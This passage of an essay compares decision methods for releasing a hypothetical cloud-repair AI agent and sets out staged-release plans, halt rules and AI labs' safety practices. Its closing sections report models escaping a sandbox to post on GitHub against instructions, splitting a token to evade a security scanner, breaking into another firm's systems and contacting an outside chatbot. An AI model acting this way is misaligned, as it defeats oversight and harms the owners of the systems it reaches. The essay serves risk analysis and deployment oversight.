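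| Rule and inputs | Choice | Deciding numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, mean $f$ of 0.01 | Full release | Worth 9, against 5.8 for reviewed release |
| Info-gap, estimate 0.01, $r = 3$ | Reviewed release | Tolerates an error of 0.14, against 0.06 for full release |
| Info-gap, estimate 0.01, $r = 5.5$ | Full release | Tolerates 0.035, against 0.015 for reviewed release |
| RDM, count of passes, $r = 3$ | Reviewed release | Passes in 15 futures of 24, against 12 for full release |
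| Minimax regret, $f$ up to 0.5 | Reviewed release | Largest regret 6, against 8 for no release |
| The same, with the sandbox study added | No release | Largest regret 8, against 11 for reviewed release |
| Maximin, $f$ up to 0.5 | No release | Worst value 2, against −4 for reviewed release |

Expected value and info-gap at $r = 3$ both start from an estimate of 0.01 for $f$. The expected value calculation uses this estimate as the mean, while info-gap allows for error in it. If the estimate is right, a developer who follows info-gap gives up 3.2 per task. But part of the disagreement between the methods comes from treating a best guess as a mean. Suppose $f$ is probably 0.01 but has a 10% chance of being 0.5, because the customers' monitoring may be badly designed. The best guess is still 0.01, but the mean is 0.059. Full release is then worth 4.1 per task on average and reviewed release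 4.8, so maximizing expected value also leads to review.

RDM can disagree with expected value even when both weight the futures equally. If each of the 24 futures has the same probability, reviewed release averages about −0.04, full release −7.25 and no release 2, so expected value favours no release. RDM's count of passes favours reviewed release because a value of −39 counts the same as a value of 1.

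Maximin and minimax regret disagree over the same range of $f$ because only minimax regret counts the loss from holding back a good agent.

Reviewed release ranks first under the basic versions of both info-gap and minimax regret, but for unrelated reasons. Raising $r$ to 5.5 changes the top option under info-gap but not under minimax regret, while raising the limit on $f$ to 0.7 does the reverse. A developer who reports that several methods agree should therefore also report which changes would make them disagree.

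### Info-gap and RDM on one climate problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used info-gap and RDM to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might have a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. Hall had published work using info-gap, and Lempert had helped develop RDM. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. The researchers found that the methods differ in how they order the steps of the analysis, treat gains and losses, and use partial information about probabilities.

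Sniedovich (2011), a hostile source, gives more detail in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, having examined the manuscript before publication. The manuscript compared four strategies in 2,662 futures, using a model of the climate and economy in which carbon dioxide above an uncertain level could make a major Atlantic current system collapse. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, also used a model of this kind to compare decision criteria.

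Sniedovich objected that four strategies and 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, so the researchers could have checked them all instead of measuring robustness only around an estimate. This seems right, and it applies to the cloud agent too. A developer who has already simulated every option in every future should look at all the results. Sniedovich also complained that he could not check the calculations because the manuscript did not specify how the model computed a strategy's payoff in each future.

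The manuscript stated that neither method gives "a strict ranking of alternative decisions", only a summary of trade-offs for people to judge. Sniedovich called this a distortion, because Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to prefer the more robust option. But the manuscript's version better describes how a careful developer would use the results.

Switching from expected value to regret can have a larger effect. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, found that a regret-averse framework favours faster emissions cuts than one that maximises expected outcomes, because a weak climate policy can turn out much worse than an overly strict one. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* reports that infrastructure planners like minimax regret partly because it is conservative. Minimax regret isn't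 always conservative, though. It favoured full release of the refund agent, because the larger regret there came from being too cautious.

A comparison can also depend on how analysts define each method. Zhang and MacKenzie (2016), in *Analyzing Different Decision-Making Methods for Situations with Deep Uncertainty*, applied expected utility, info-gap and RDM to the placement of limited security resources. Their version of RDM scored each option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected regret over a set of probability distributions. They found this version less sensitive to the estimated probabilities, but they did not use it to search for failure conditions, so the result provides little evidence about scenario discovery.

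### How many animals to test

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, by Matthias Troffaes and John Paul Gosling, compares methods on a problem small enough to solve completely. Customs officers must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. Testing costs rise steeply with the number tested. A positive result means destroying the herd, which costs 100,000. Letting through even one infected animal costs 10 million. The officers don't know the probability that an animal is infected.

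For the Bayesian analysis, Troffaes and Gosling tried four probability distributions for the infection rate, with means from 0.0002 to 0.0016, and the best number of animals to test rose from 2 to 10. For info-gap, they raised the highest acceptable expected cost from 0.5 million to 4 million, and the most robust number rose from 2 to 13. With a limit of about 3 million, info-gap recommended testing 10 animals, which matched the highest Bayesian recommendation. They did not find this very surprising, because the inputs to the two analyses assumed similar amounts of uncertainty. Both methods still required the analyst to use judgement in choosing either the mean infection rate or the highest acceptable expected cost.

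The third analysis used a set of probability distributions. It ruled out a given number of tests only if another number had a lower expected cost under every distribution. With infection rates up to about 0.0015, this left every number from 1 to 10. The info-gap answer was 10, the largest of these.

The researchers then proved a theorem that explains this kind of match between info-gap and a rule that chooses the option whose worst expected result, over a set of probabilities, is best. For the cloud agent, a horizon of 0.14 means $f$ can be as high as 0.15, where full release is worth −5, reviewed release 3 and no release 2. The worst-case rule therefore chooses reviewed release. If the manager sets $r$ at exactly 3, info-gap does too, because reviewed release is the only option that still meets the requirement at that horizon.

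The theorem assumes that the requirement equals the best worst-case result at the chosen horizon, and that this result starts getting worse as soon as the horizon grows. The second assumption fails for the cloud agent at $r = 2$ and a horizon of 0.19. Reviewed release and no release then both have a worst case of 2, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. Info-gap ranks no release higher because it is worth 2 however high $f$ goes. Troffaes and Gosling think that any reasonable person would probably agree with info-gap in such a case. They favour the worst-case rule in another case, where costs jump at some horizon and info-gap can rate two options equally robust even though one costs less at every horizon.

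A second theorem is more useful in practice. Under similar conditions, info-gap never selects an option that is worse than some other single option under every probability in the set. A developer can therefore vary $r$ and collect the options that info-gap selects. For the cloud agent with $f$ up to 0.15, raising $r$ from 3 to above 5 gives reviewed release and then full release, which are the only two options worth considering. In other problems, this search may miss some options worth considering.

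### The case for using a probability anyway

Supporters of expected value object that a decision-maker can always form a probability and should then use it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses a version of this view from the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence about climate change does not determine all the probabilities but still advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximise expected value.

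For the cloud agent, the developer only has to decide which of three ranges contains the mean of $f$. With $L$ and $m$ fixed, the value of each option is linear in $f$, so its average depends only on that mean. Full release is best if the mean is below 0.05, reviewed release if it is between 0.05 and 0.2, and no release if it is higher. If $f$ must be either 0.01 or 0.5, reviewed release is best whenever the chance of 0.5 is between about 8% and 39%, so two people could disagree a great deal about that chance and still make the same choice.

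A developer who refuses to name a probability is still making a bet. Whatever method the developer uses, reviewed release has the highest average value only if the mean of $f$ is between 0.05 and 0.2. A reader's letter in Gelman's blog post *What is Info-Gap Theory?* cites a general theorem by Wald, who also proposed maximin. The theorem says that a decision rule is optimal under some prior (a set of starting probabilities) if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. Many statisticians conclude that it is pointless to work outside the Bayesian framework.

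The theorem is awkward for minimax regret. When the developer added the sandbox study, minimax regret chose no release, but no release isn't best under any mean. It beats reviewed release only if the mean is above 0.2, and it beats the study only if the mean is below about 0.14. The developer could do better by using reviewed release for 41% of tasks and the study for the rest. That split is worth about 2.5 at every value of $f$, compared with 2 for no release. (Minimax regret would prefer the split to no release too, if somebody had put it on the menu.)

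Using probabilities can also expose mistakes, as the statistician Radford Neal points out in a comment on Gelman's post. Suppose the developer thinks that 10% of customers have bad monitoring, that half of those will suffer an outage, and that 3% of all customers will suffer one. These numbers can't all be right, because the first two imply that at least 5% of all customers will suffer an outage. An info-gap analyst who picks an estimate and a measure of distance has no such check. Gelman had not studied info-gap closely, but he thought its mathematics looked like a distraction from modelling the decision directly.

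### When the mean rests on very little

Wald's theorem doesn't determine which prior the developer should use. Before the study was an option, full release, reviewed release and no release were each best for some value of the mean, so the developer still needs evidence about the mean. The engineers' count of 20 alerts in 2,000 is good evidence about ordinary customers but no evidence about the chance of getting customers for whom $f$ is 0.5, and the mean depends mostly on that chance.

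Underestimating the mean can also do more harm than overestimating it. At a mean of 0.04, full release is worth 6 and reviewed release 5.2, so choosing review by mistake loses 0.8. At a mean of 0.15, full release is worth −5 and reviewed release 3, so choosing full release by mistake loses 8. Mogensen and Thorstad see a similar worry behind RDM, namely that the best option under one guess may be catastrophic under others that the evidence does not rule out.

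If the developer can't decide between means of 0.04 and 0.15, a Bayesian can give them equal weight, and the resulting mean of 0.095 favours review. This is a good answer if the developer has some reason for the weights, but otherwise they are another guess.

The problem is worse when people's estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If the developer's mean is 0.02 and an outside reviewer's is 0.12, the developer wants full release and the reviewer wants review. A simple average of 0.07 favours review, but giving the developer's estimate more than 70% of the weight brings the mean below 0.05, which favours full release. The two are then arguing about whom to trust rather than about customers, and one of them may gain from the release.

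A manager who sees only an expected value of 4.8 can't tell whether the mean came from a thousand inspected customers or a short meeting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with this problem by reporting confidence separately from likelihood, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. A developer could do the same and still choose by expected value.

The mean of $f$ is also not enough if $L$ and $m$ can vary with it. Suppose ordinary conditions ($f = 0.01$, $L = 100$, $m = 0.8$) and a major outage ($f = 0.09$, $L = 300$, $m = 0.5$) are equally likely. If the developer puts the average of each factor into the formula, reviewed release appears to be worth 2.5, which is better than no release. Its true average value is −0.85, which is lower because all three factors get worse together in an outage. The developer therefore needs a joint probability distribution for the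 three factors, which is much harder to defend than a mean for one.

Analysts can reduce the number of probabilities they need by looking for failures first. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of the water supply for metropolitan Boston. The analysts began by finding the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the reservoirs would be less than 95% reliable, rather than with a detailed climate forecast. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely those conditions were. However, this method does not distinguish a slight shortage from a severe one. For the cloud agent at $r = 3$, analysts would need to judge only how likely $f$ is to exceed 0.15, so a value of 2.8 at $f = 0.16$ would count the same as a value of −4 at $f = 0.5$.

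### Whether robustness assumes probabilities covertly

Robust satisficing means preferring the option that meets a requirement in the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether it avoids probabilities, since finding the widest range requires some measure of size.

The answer can depend on how the range of $f$ is measured. Measured by length, the sandbox study met a requirement of 3 over the largest share of the range from 0 to 0.5. If each doubling of $f$ counts equally instead, starting from 0.001, reviewed release has the largest share, at about 81%, compared with 68% for full release and 14% for the study. Choosing between these measures is much like choosing a prior.

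Some early robustness measures used probabilities openly. In 1966 Starr gave equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their measure matched expected value with equal probabilities if acceptable outcomes were worth 1 and all others 0. If a robustness measure is a probability, a developer can use it to calculate a single average, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

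Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply that analysts can use if they count probability distributions instead of futures. When the evidence is vague, the right beliefs may be just as vague, and the whole set of distributions describes them. On this view, no single distribution is the correct one, so the share of distributions that favour an option is not the probability that the option is right.

They are not sure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for analysts who count futures, as RDM analysts usually do, because exactly one future will happen. The count of 15 passes in 24 is therefore hard to distinguish from a probability. Comparing reviewed release with full release doesn't require the count, though, because reviewed release passed in every tested future where full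 release did.

### Why "good enough" instead of "best"

Even with an acceptable measure, the developer could look for the option that is *best* over the widest range, rather than one that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad defend "good enough" by comparing the choice to an election in which each probability distribution is a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter supports one favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, where voters support every option they find acceptable.

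When each expert has one vote, similar options can split the vote and let a less popular option win. Suppose four experts put the mean of $f$ at 0.03 and six put it at 0.1. Full release is best at 0.03 and reviewed release is best at 0.1, so reviewed release wins by six votes to four. But if the developer offers two nearly identical kinds of review, one by the customer's staff and one by its own, and the six experts divide equally between them, full release wins with four votes against three and three. Under approval voting with $r = 3$, all ten experts accept both kinds of review and only four accept full release.

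This protection holds only if the requirement is fixed. RDM studies often define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the other available options, so adding an option can still change the winner. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold. They add that a catastrophic outcome has zero regret if no option would have done better, but it is still a catastrophe.

The argument from voting is only a partial defence. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that approval voting may be better than giving each voter a single vote and still worse than other voting methods, some of which need no threshold for acceptability. They also suggest that the developer need not rely on robust satisficing alone. If several options are equally robust, the developer can choose among them on other grounds, starting by removing any option that another beats in every case.

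### Shortcuts for institutions

Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives a defence that someone committed to expected value could accept. It separates the standard that makes a decision right from the procedure people use to reach it. Maximising expected value may be the right standard even when calculating expected value is a bad procedure. For example, people who act out of love for their families may do more good than people who calculate the value of each kindness.

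An institution under deep uncertainty may be in a similar position. A full probability model would be very expensive, and many consultants would refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. With little data, a complicated model can fit noise and predict worse than a simple one. Info-gap and RDM are then heuristics that may lead to higher expected value than trying to calculate it. Thorstad thinks they suit institutions, which often decide in groups, face high stakes, and have the staff to run the analysis. Planners of London's flood defences, who had to prepare for a century of rising seas, used ideas from such methods to supplement conventional analysis.

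The same defence applies to Sniedovich's complaint that info-gap is only maximin. The choice rules may be old, but the methods also help people build a model, look for options and decide when to stop. This defence is stronger for RDM than for info-gap, because RDM's description of the failures led to the idea of requiring tested backups for the cloud agent, whereas info-gap mostly ranks options already proposed.

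Whether these shortcuts work well is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the long-term results of decisions made with RDM are not yet known. The argument that expected value takes too much work to calculate also does not apply to a problem as simple as the cloud agent with one uncertain factor, where the calculation takes a few seconds. The reason to use another method in that case is the lack of a defensible mean.

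### Using a set of probabilities

A developer can also keep using probabilities without choosing a single one. Suppose the developer and reviewer agree only that the mean of $f$ is between 0.01 and 0.12. As the mean rises across that range, the value of full release falls from 9 to −2, and the value of reviewed release falls from 5.8 to 3.6. Not releasing is worth 2, which is less than reviewed release at every mean in the range, so both can rule it out without agreeing on a mean.

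Choosing between the remaining two options requires another rule. A permissive rule allows both, because each is best under at least one probability in the set. A worst-case rule chooses reviewed release, because its worst-case value is 3.6 and the other option's is −2. If the range of probabilities extended to 0.25, reviewed release could be worth as little as 1, and the worst-case rule would choose no release. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set of probabilities to a committee and object that these rules give individual members too much power. The most pessimistic members decide under the worst-case rule, while the permissive rule lets any member approve an option that all the others reject.

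Under infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research, an agent averages over the possibilities that have probabilities and assumes the worst about the others. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple version and tested it on a two-armed bandit, a game like a slot machine with two levers.

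The first lever gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret was at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chose the first.

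This is weaker evidence against Bayesian methods than the paper's title suggests. Each Bayesian agent in the test was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of those pairs made the first lever look better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent never changes its choice, even if the first lever keeps paying more. That is sensible if an opponent controls the odds, but otherwise the agent gives up reward it could have had.

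Another of their experiments shows how this caution can both help and hurt. One lever paid with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but in "risky" worlds pulling the better lever sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever was better, but none to whether the world was risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
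|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky worlds and had far less regret in the safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian prior was badly wrong, so its value to a developer depends on how likely that is.

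A developer can apply the same mixture by hand. Suppose tests of the reviewers support a 75% chance that $m$ is 0.8 and a 25% chance that it is 0.5, so on average 27.5% of the loss gets past review. If $f$ could be anything up to 0.12 and is unrelated to $m$, the worst average value of reviewed release is $6 - 100 \times 0.12 \times 0.275 = 2.7$. This is better than no release, and the developer doesn't need a probability for $f$ to work it out.

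### Choosing a method from the available inputs

Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues interviewed decision-makers, including World Bank project leaders, for *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* and concluded that no single method is best in general. They recommend offering a range of methods, with guidance on when to use each. For an agent release, the choice should depend mainly on which inputs the developer can defend to a reviewer.

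Break-even points are the place to start, because they need only the formulas and the requirement. If every credible value of $f$ for the cloud agent is between 0.05 and 0.15, reviewed release is both the best option and good enough at $r = 3$, and the choice of method hardly matters. If the credible values cross a break-even point, the developer needs one of the following:

- Expected value suits a developer who has a mean based on tasks like those in deployment. Zhang and MacKenzie also recommend it when people have high confidence in the probabilities.
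- Info-gap is useful when the developer has a reasonable estimate but doesn't know how wrong it could be, especially if only one factor is uncertain.
- RDM is the best choice when the developer has a suitable simulator, many factors interact, and there is still time to change the release.
- Minimax regret suits a developer who can defend a limit on $f$ and the list of options, but not a mean.
- A set of probabilities makes sense when several experts have given reasons for different estimates. The developer can discard the options that lose under all of them before anyone argues about the rest.

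The developer should choose the method and its inputs before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone determined to release the cloud agent fully could justify it by choosing a mean of 0.04 in expected value, a requirement of 5.5 in info-gap, a requirement of 4 in RDM or a limit of 0.08 in minimax regret.

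## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

A developer who has chosen reviewed release for the cloud agent can start with a few customers, watch what happens, and widen the release if conditions stay favourable. This protects people only if the developer writes a plan before the first customer signs up. The plan lists the assumptions the release depends on, signposts (observations that would show an assumption failing), an action for each signpost, and the name of a person who can halt the release.

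### From failure conditions to a plan

In the simulated futures, reviewed release usually fell below the requirement of 3 when $f$ was at least 0.1 and $L$ was at least 100. The nominal estimate of $L$ is 100, which already meets the second condition, so the plan depends mainly on keeping $f$ below 0.1. The effectiveness of review should also be monitored, because review prevented only half the loss in both failures outside those conditions.

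| Assumption | Signpost | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ stays well below 0.1 | In 100 recent alerts from one customer, engineers find at least 5 that the agent could have cleared without a repair | Stop adding customers and examine another 100; if 5 of those also qualify, halt the agent at that customer |
| $L$ stays near 100 | The average unrepaired fault costs more than 150, or a test restore from backup fails | Remove the agent's access to the affected systems |
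| Review prevents at least two thirds of the loss | Reviewers approve planted actions that would have caused over a third of the total damage | Suspend consequential actions until the reviewers pass a new test |
| The simulator covers the ways the agent fails | A failure matches no factor in the simulator | Add no customers until analysts have added the factor and rerun the futures |

The first trigger is half of 0.1, partly because 0.1 was only one of the values the developer happened to test. The developer also has to consider the triggers' combined effect, because the formula multiplies the three factors. If $f$ reached 0.05, $L$ reached 150 and $m$ fell to two thirds at the same time, reviewed release would still be worth 3.5.

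Batches of 100 are large enough for this. If $f$ is really 0.1, about 98% of batches will contain five or more distinguishing situations, and if it is 0.01, about 0.3% will. With 20 customers and a batch from each every week, that 0.3% still means three or four false alarms a year. The first response is therefore only a freeze and a second batch, because people soon learn to ignore an alarm that shuts everything down unnecessarily.

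This count, like the engineers' earlier count of past alerts, covers alerts that the agent *could* have cleared without a repair, so it can show a rise in $f$ before the agent does any damage.

The person who can halt the release, perhaps the operations manager, should be able to do so alone and at any hour, but restarting should require a second person's signature. The rule should also say what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for model training. A highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without such a default, people tend to wait. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* recounts that an OpenAI team saw agents communicating through a message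 board, an early warning of a serious security incident, but did not halt the work or report what it had seen to more senior staff.

### When a pilot is worth more than waiting

A pilot costs money and delays the benefits of full release, so the developer needs a reason to run one. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. The firm's surplus from using AI is $Akm$, where $m$ is the quality of the AI available, $k$ is the firm's skill at using it, and $A$ is the importance of the job. Deploying costs $I$, which the firm can't recover, and a system installed now gets only a fraction $\rho$ of later improvements.

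A firm that waits sees the future quality, $M$, before deciding whether to deploy. A firm that runs a pilot pays $p$, raises its skill from $k_0$ to $k_0 + \ell$, and then faces the same decision. The pilot is at least as good as waiting when

$$p \le \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A(k_0+\ell)M - I,\ 0) - \max(Ak_0M - I,\ 0)\big],$$

where $\delta$ discounts later payoffs. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the extra skill improves the later decision. A polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing reusable is worth nothing by this standard.

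In one illustration, AI has a quality of 1 today and an expected quality of 1.8 later. A pilot costing 0.12 has a net value of 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting, and would beat waiting at any cost up to about 0.22. Deploying at once is worth −0.098 if the installed system captures a fifth of the improvement, but 0.358 if it captures four fifths. More uncertainty about $M$, with the same average, doesn't change the value of deploying at once. It never lowers the value of piloting or waiting, and usually raises it, because the firm can decline to deploy if AI disappoints. When $\rho$ is low, faster expected progress can be a reason to delay. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose the numbers for illustration, so the threshold is more useful than the values.

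The model fits the cloud agent only loosely. In the model, the firm is uncertain about how good AI will become, and a pilot adds a known amount of skill, so the firm never learns from a pilot that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The firm can lose at most $p$ on a pilot, but a pilot of the cloud agent would run on real systems. In the worst of the 24 simulated futures, where reviewed release is worth −39 per task, a pilot of 300 tasks would lose 11,700.

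The developer can use the same argument with information in place of skill. Suppose $f$ is either 0.01 or 0.5, and a pilot would reveal which. The total loss from the pilot, including any damage it does, is 1 per task when spread over the whole deployment. After the pilot, the developer chooses full release or no release.

| Plan | Value if $f$ is 0.01 | Value if $f$ is 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
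| Full release now | 9 | −40 | 42 |
| Reviewed release now | 5.8 | −4 | 6 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Pilot, then choose | 8 | 1 | 1 |

On average, the pilot beats full release if the chance that $f$ is 0.5 is above 2.4%, and it beats waiting if that chance is below 86%. It beats reviewed release at any probability. So two people who put the chance at 5% and 60% should both want the pilot.

Tewari's threshold needs a probability distribution for $M$. When nobody can defend a distribution for $f$, the developer can compare regrets instead, and the pilot again ranks first, with a largest regret of 1. But this result depends heavily on the pilot measuring $f$ correctly and on $f$ staying the same afterwards. If $f$ were 0.01 during the pilot and rose to 0.5 after full release, each task would lose 40, plus the 1 spent on the pilot.

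### What 300 clean tasks can prove

Suppose the pilot runs 300 independent tasks without a failure. If the true failure rate were $u$, the chance of this would be $(1-u)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The developer can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below about 1% for tasks drawn from the same mix. This shows that the mix is well outside the conditions in which reviewed release usually fails, and 29 tasks without a failure would already put the rate below 10%. But if each failure causes a loss of 1,000, a 1% failure rate would make full release worth nothing.

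The tasks must also be independent. If they come from ten customers, and the agent either fails throughout a customer's systems or not at all, the pilot provides only ten observations, and the upper limit on the share of bad customers is about 26%. The testers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half, the 1% limit on the failure rate doubles to 2%.

If the mix of tasks changes, the guarantee no longer holds at all. Suppose the agent always silences one kind of alert, which makes up one task in 1,000 during the pilot. A pilot of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of never including that kind. If a software update later makes it one task in ten, the failure rate will rise to at least 10%, even if the pilot showed no failures.

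The developer can get a more robust result by testing each kind of task separately. If there are three kinds of alert and the agent handles about 410 tasks of each without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that all three failure rates are below 1%. Any mix of the three then also has a failure rate below 1%, so the result still holds if the proportions change. It doesn't cover a new kind of alert, or a change within an existing kind that affects how the agent behaves.

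### What laboratories do now

Published safety rules for the largest models already include some of these parts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as three separate stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, and OpenAI depends more on the model behaving well.

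Any staged release faces a difficulty because each stage produces evidence under safeguards that the next stage relaxes. If a cloud agent has never damaged a database while people approved its actions, that doesn't show what it would do without that approval.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for research work that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops if the system breaks down. The developer of the cloud agent could copy this by giving the agent permissions that expire every minute unless a central service renews them, but they would also need a way to finish or undo a repair that the halt interrupts. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the 35 seconds doesn't apply to products that customers are using, for which OpenAI has separate shutdown procedures.

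OpenAI also wants written safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star", so they are still more of a goal than a working procedure.

There is some evidence that limited release finds failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used under monitoring. It was told to post some results only to Slack, but the project's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it split a login token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.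 OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When the company replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and everything they missed was low severity.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. That record covered one kind of use, and 日本時事新聞 reports that in the same month, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

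At least one model has also reached a threshold that its developer set in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards before release.

Other laboratories have comparable rules. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advises setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability. In August 2026 Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety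 monitoring*. Anthropic and OpenAI both release some models to selected partners first.

None of the rules described here uses info-gap, Robust Decision Making or minimax regret by name. Their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. That makes sense for cyberattacks, but a capability threshold would not detect a rise in $f$ caused by new customers.

### Whether the person in charge understands the plan

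A manager with the authority to halt a release may not recognise when to use it. Barrett and colleagues worry that time pressure and AI-written documents will leave decision-makers with an impressive safety case that they don't fully understand. In August 2026 they proposed that the decision-maker sign a Personal Understanding Statement, in addition to the written record of the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. An assessor then checks whether the decision-maker can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each of these.

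For the cloud agent, an assessor could show the operations manager a record in which the agent cleared a disk alert and the website was still working, but the disk was 97% full. A manager who calls that a success is judging the agent by its proxy goal. The assessor could then ask what would have to change if the loss from each mistake tripled. With $L$ at 300 and $m$ at 0.8, reviewed release only just meets the requirement when $f$ is 0.05, so the trigger of 5 alerts in 100 would come too late.

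These interview tests seem worth using even though they are still untried. They take fewer resources than a pilot, and a wrong answer is easy to act on. A good answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because someone who reasons well in an interview may still hesitate to order a halt that would cut off a major customer.

### How a staged release can fail

Some harm is already permanent by the time anyone stops the agent. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants in the project had already seen the method and built on it. That did little damage, but a leaked list of passwords would spread in the same way. In the early stages, the developer can prevent the agent from taking actions that nobody could undo. For example, the agent might have no access to passwords, and might mark old backups for deletion in 30 days instead of deleting them immediately.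 This works only for actions the developer recognises as irreversible, and it provides no evidence about how the agent will use those powers when it eventually gets them.

Damage can also build up before the signal arrives. If an agent silences a customer's disk alert and the database takes five days to fill, an agent handling 40 tasks a day for that customer will complete 200 more before the database fails. Checking the disk as soon as the alert clears would reveal the problem sooner. Waiting longer between stages than the slowest known failure takes to appear would keep the release from expanding before such a failure is seen, but that wait may be too short for a failure nobody has thought of.

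A 35-second halt starts only when someone orders it, so human response time adds to the delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another 2.5 hours. If the cloud agent handled 200 tasks an hour across all its customers, it would complete about two in 35 seconds and 500 in 2.5 hours. The developer can let the monitor halt the agent automatically, but false alarms would then cause more interruptions, some of them during urgent repairs.

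Early customers may be unlike later ones. The plan for the cloud agent deliberately increases this difference by starting with customers whose monitoring the engineers have inspected. Good results with those customers are weak evidence of how the agent would behave at a company whose alerts are easy to silence. Drawing pilot customers at random from everyone the agent will serve would fix the bias but expose badly monitored companies to an untested agent. A reasonable compromise is to copy a few of those companies' systems into a sandbox and plant faults there. The copies still represent only today's customers, and the sandbox leaves out the real staff, who might approve the agent's actions out of habit.

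Commercial pressure can weaken stop rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, while keeping its own safeguards at a "more protective" level (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Safeguards also use a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. These pressures don't always prevent a pause, though. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

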